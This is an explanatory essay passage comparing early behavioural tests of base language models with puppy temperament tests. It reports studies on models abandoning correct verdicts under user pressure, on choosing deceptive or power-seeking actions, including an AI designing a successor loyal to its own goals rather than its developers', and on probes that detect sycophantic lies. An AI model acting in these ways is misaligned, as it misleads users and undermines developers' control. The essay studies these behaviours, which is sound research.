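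The average amount that models gave way under pressure changed only moderately between the base and released versions, typically by 11 percentage points, but the particular accounts on which they gave way changed far more. Huang and Cai first predicted this pattern across accounts from an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then measured how much of the remaining error disappeared when they added its answers under pressure. A score of 0 means the added answers didn't help, and 1 means they made the prediction perfect. Base models had a median score of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.31. For six released models, the checkpoint after preference training scored between 0.85 and 0.98.

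Five models that had received only reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning, were an exception. Their base model scored between 0.33 and 0.94 on a measure that pooled several kinds of pressure. Tests of a base model may therefore predict its later versions much better when the later training changes it less.

Evidence on dispositions other than sycophancy is thin. Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran one of the few controlled experiments for *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly, then gave all four the same fine-tuning. In the test, a model chooses between two actions in scenarios about deception, seeking power and similar risks. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

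The base model trained on extra text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary base model. A large difference remained after fine-tuning, at 9% and 34%, when the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. But the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI was the worst before fine-tuning, at 51%, and better than the ordinary model afterwards. The researchers trained each model only once, and a choice between two written options may not predict what a model would do in a real task.

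In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues found something similar for toxic language. Small models pretrained on more toxic text produced more of it as base models, but techniques for removing toxicity then worked better on them and did less damage to their general abilities. In such a case, a developer who rejected the worst-behaved base model might reject the one that was easiest to correct.

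Tests that read a model's internal activity can also give different results after fine-tuning. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on other kinds of falsehood ranked a sycophantic lie correctly against a true statement 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the chat versions, the figures were 62% and 59%. A developer can't assume that a lie detector that works moderately well before fine-tuning will work as well afterwards.

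Comparable evidence on refusing harmful requests is even scarcer. Refusal is hard to test before fine-tuning, because a base model that doesn't help with a request may be failing to follow instructions rather than refusing.

### How far the comparison with puppies goes

After the early test, puppies and base models both go through a lot of training meant to change them. In both cases, later tests tend to predict better. At Auburn, scores at 12 months predicted which dogs would succeed, but scores at three months did not. In Huang and Cai's study, the checkpoint after preference training was a far better predictor than the base model.

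The early tests also have to differ in form from the later work. A puppy can't guide anyone across a road, so a tester runs a vacuum cleaner near it and watches how it reacts. Similarly, testers have a base model pick between two answers or continue a work log because it can't reliably hold a conversation. Either test may reflect how well the subject copes with an odd situation as much as the quality the tester wants to measure.

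The most useful difference is that a developer can copy a model. The trial fine-tune in *No Second Run* used about 0.05% as many tokens as pretraining and left the original checkpoints unchanged. A dog school can't raise a copy of a puppy for a year to see how it turns out. Developers can also fine-tune the models that score poorly on a test, and Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned all 50 of theirs. At Guiding Eyes, nobody knows how the rejected puppies would have done.

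A trial fine-tune is still only an early test. The developers of the 30-billion-parameter model have not yet given it full post-training, so nobody knows whether the trial ranked its checkpoints correctly. A trial that covers only supervised fine-tuning could miss a lot. In several of the model lines Huang and Cai followed, that stage scored between 0.39 and 0.89 at predicting where the released model would give way, and in one large model most of the pattern formed during the final reinforcement learning. Trials would probably be more informative if they included a little of every stage of the final model's training.

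Unlike puppy raisers, developers can also keep a complete record of what a model learned from. Huang and Cai found that giving way rose sharply in one model over 2,000 training steps, just as its developers introduced text containing instructions. Yang and colleagues scored whole training datasets by how strongly they activated a model's internal pattern for sycophancy. These records narrow down the possible causes but don't settle which one is responsible, because developers often change the data, method and length of training together.

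Unlike a puppy, which grows into one dog, a base model can be fine-tuned into many different models. Meta's own assistant and Hermes-3 both come from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On the peanut account, a user's disagreement raised Hermes-3's chance of abandoning its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised the Meta assistant's only from 49% to 60%. No single forecast from the base model could have been right for both. Testing one fine-tuned version is also a poor substitute for testing another. Huang and Cai listed the 20% of accounts on which user pressure most affected Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. A list made by testing its previous training stage was 90% correct, and one made by testing a different model with the same base was 50% correct, compared with 20% for a random list.

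The dog studies can't show how well any test of a base model will work, because some of the reasons puppy tests fail, such as fear that develops after the test, have no obvious counterpart in a model. The dog studies do have the advantage of often following hundreds of separate animals. Many of the model studies compare only three to six models, or checkpoints from a single training run, which are far more alike than unrelated dogs. Repeating Zeng and colleagues' experiment with honesty and refusal in place of question answering would give much better evidence on whether dispositions can be predicted.
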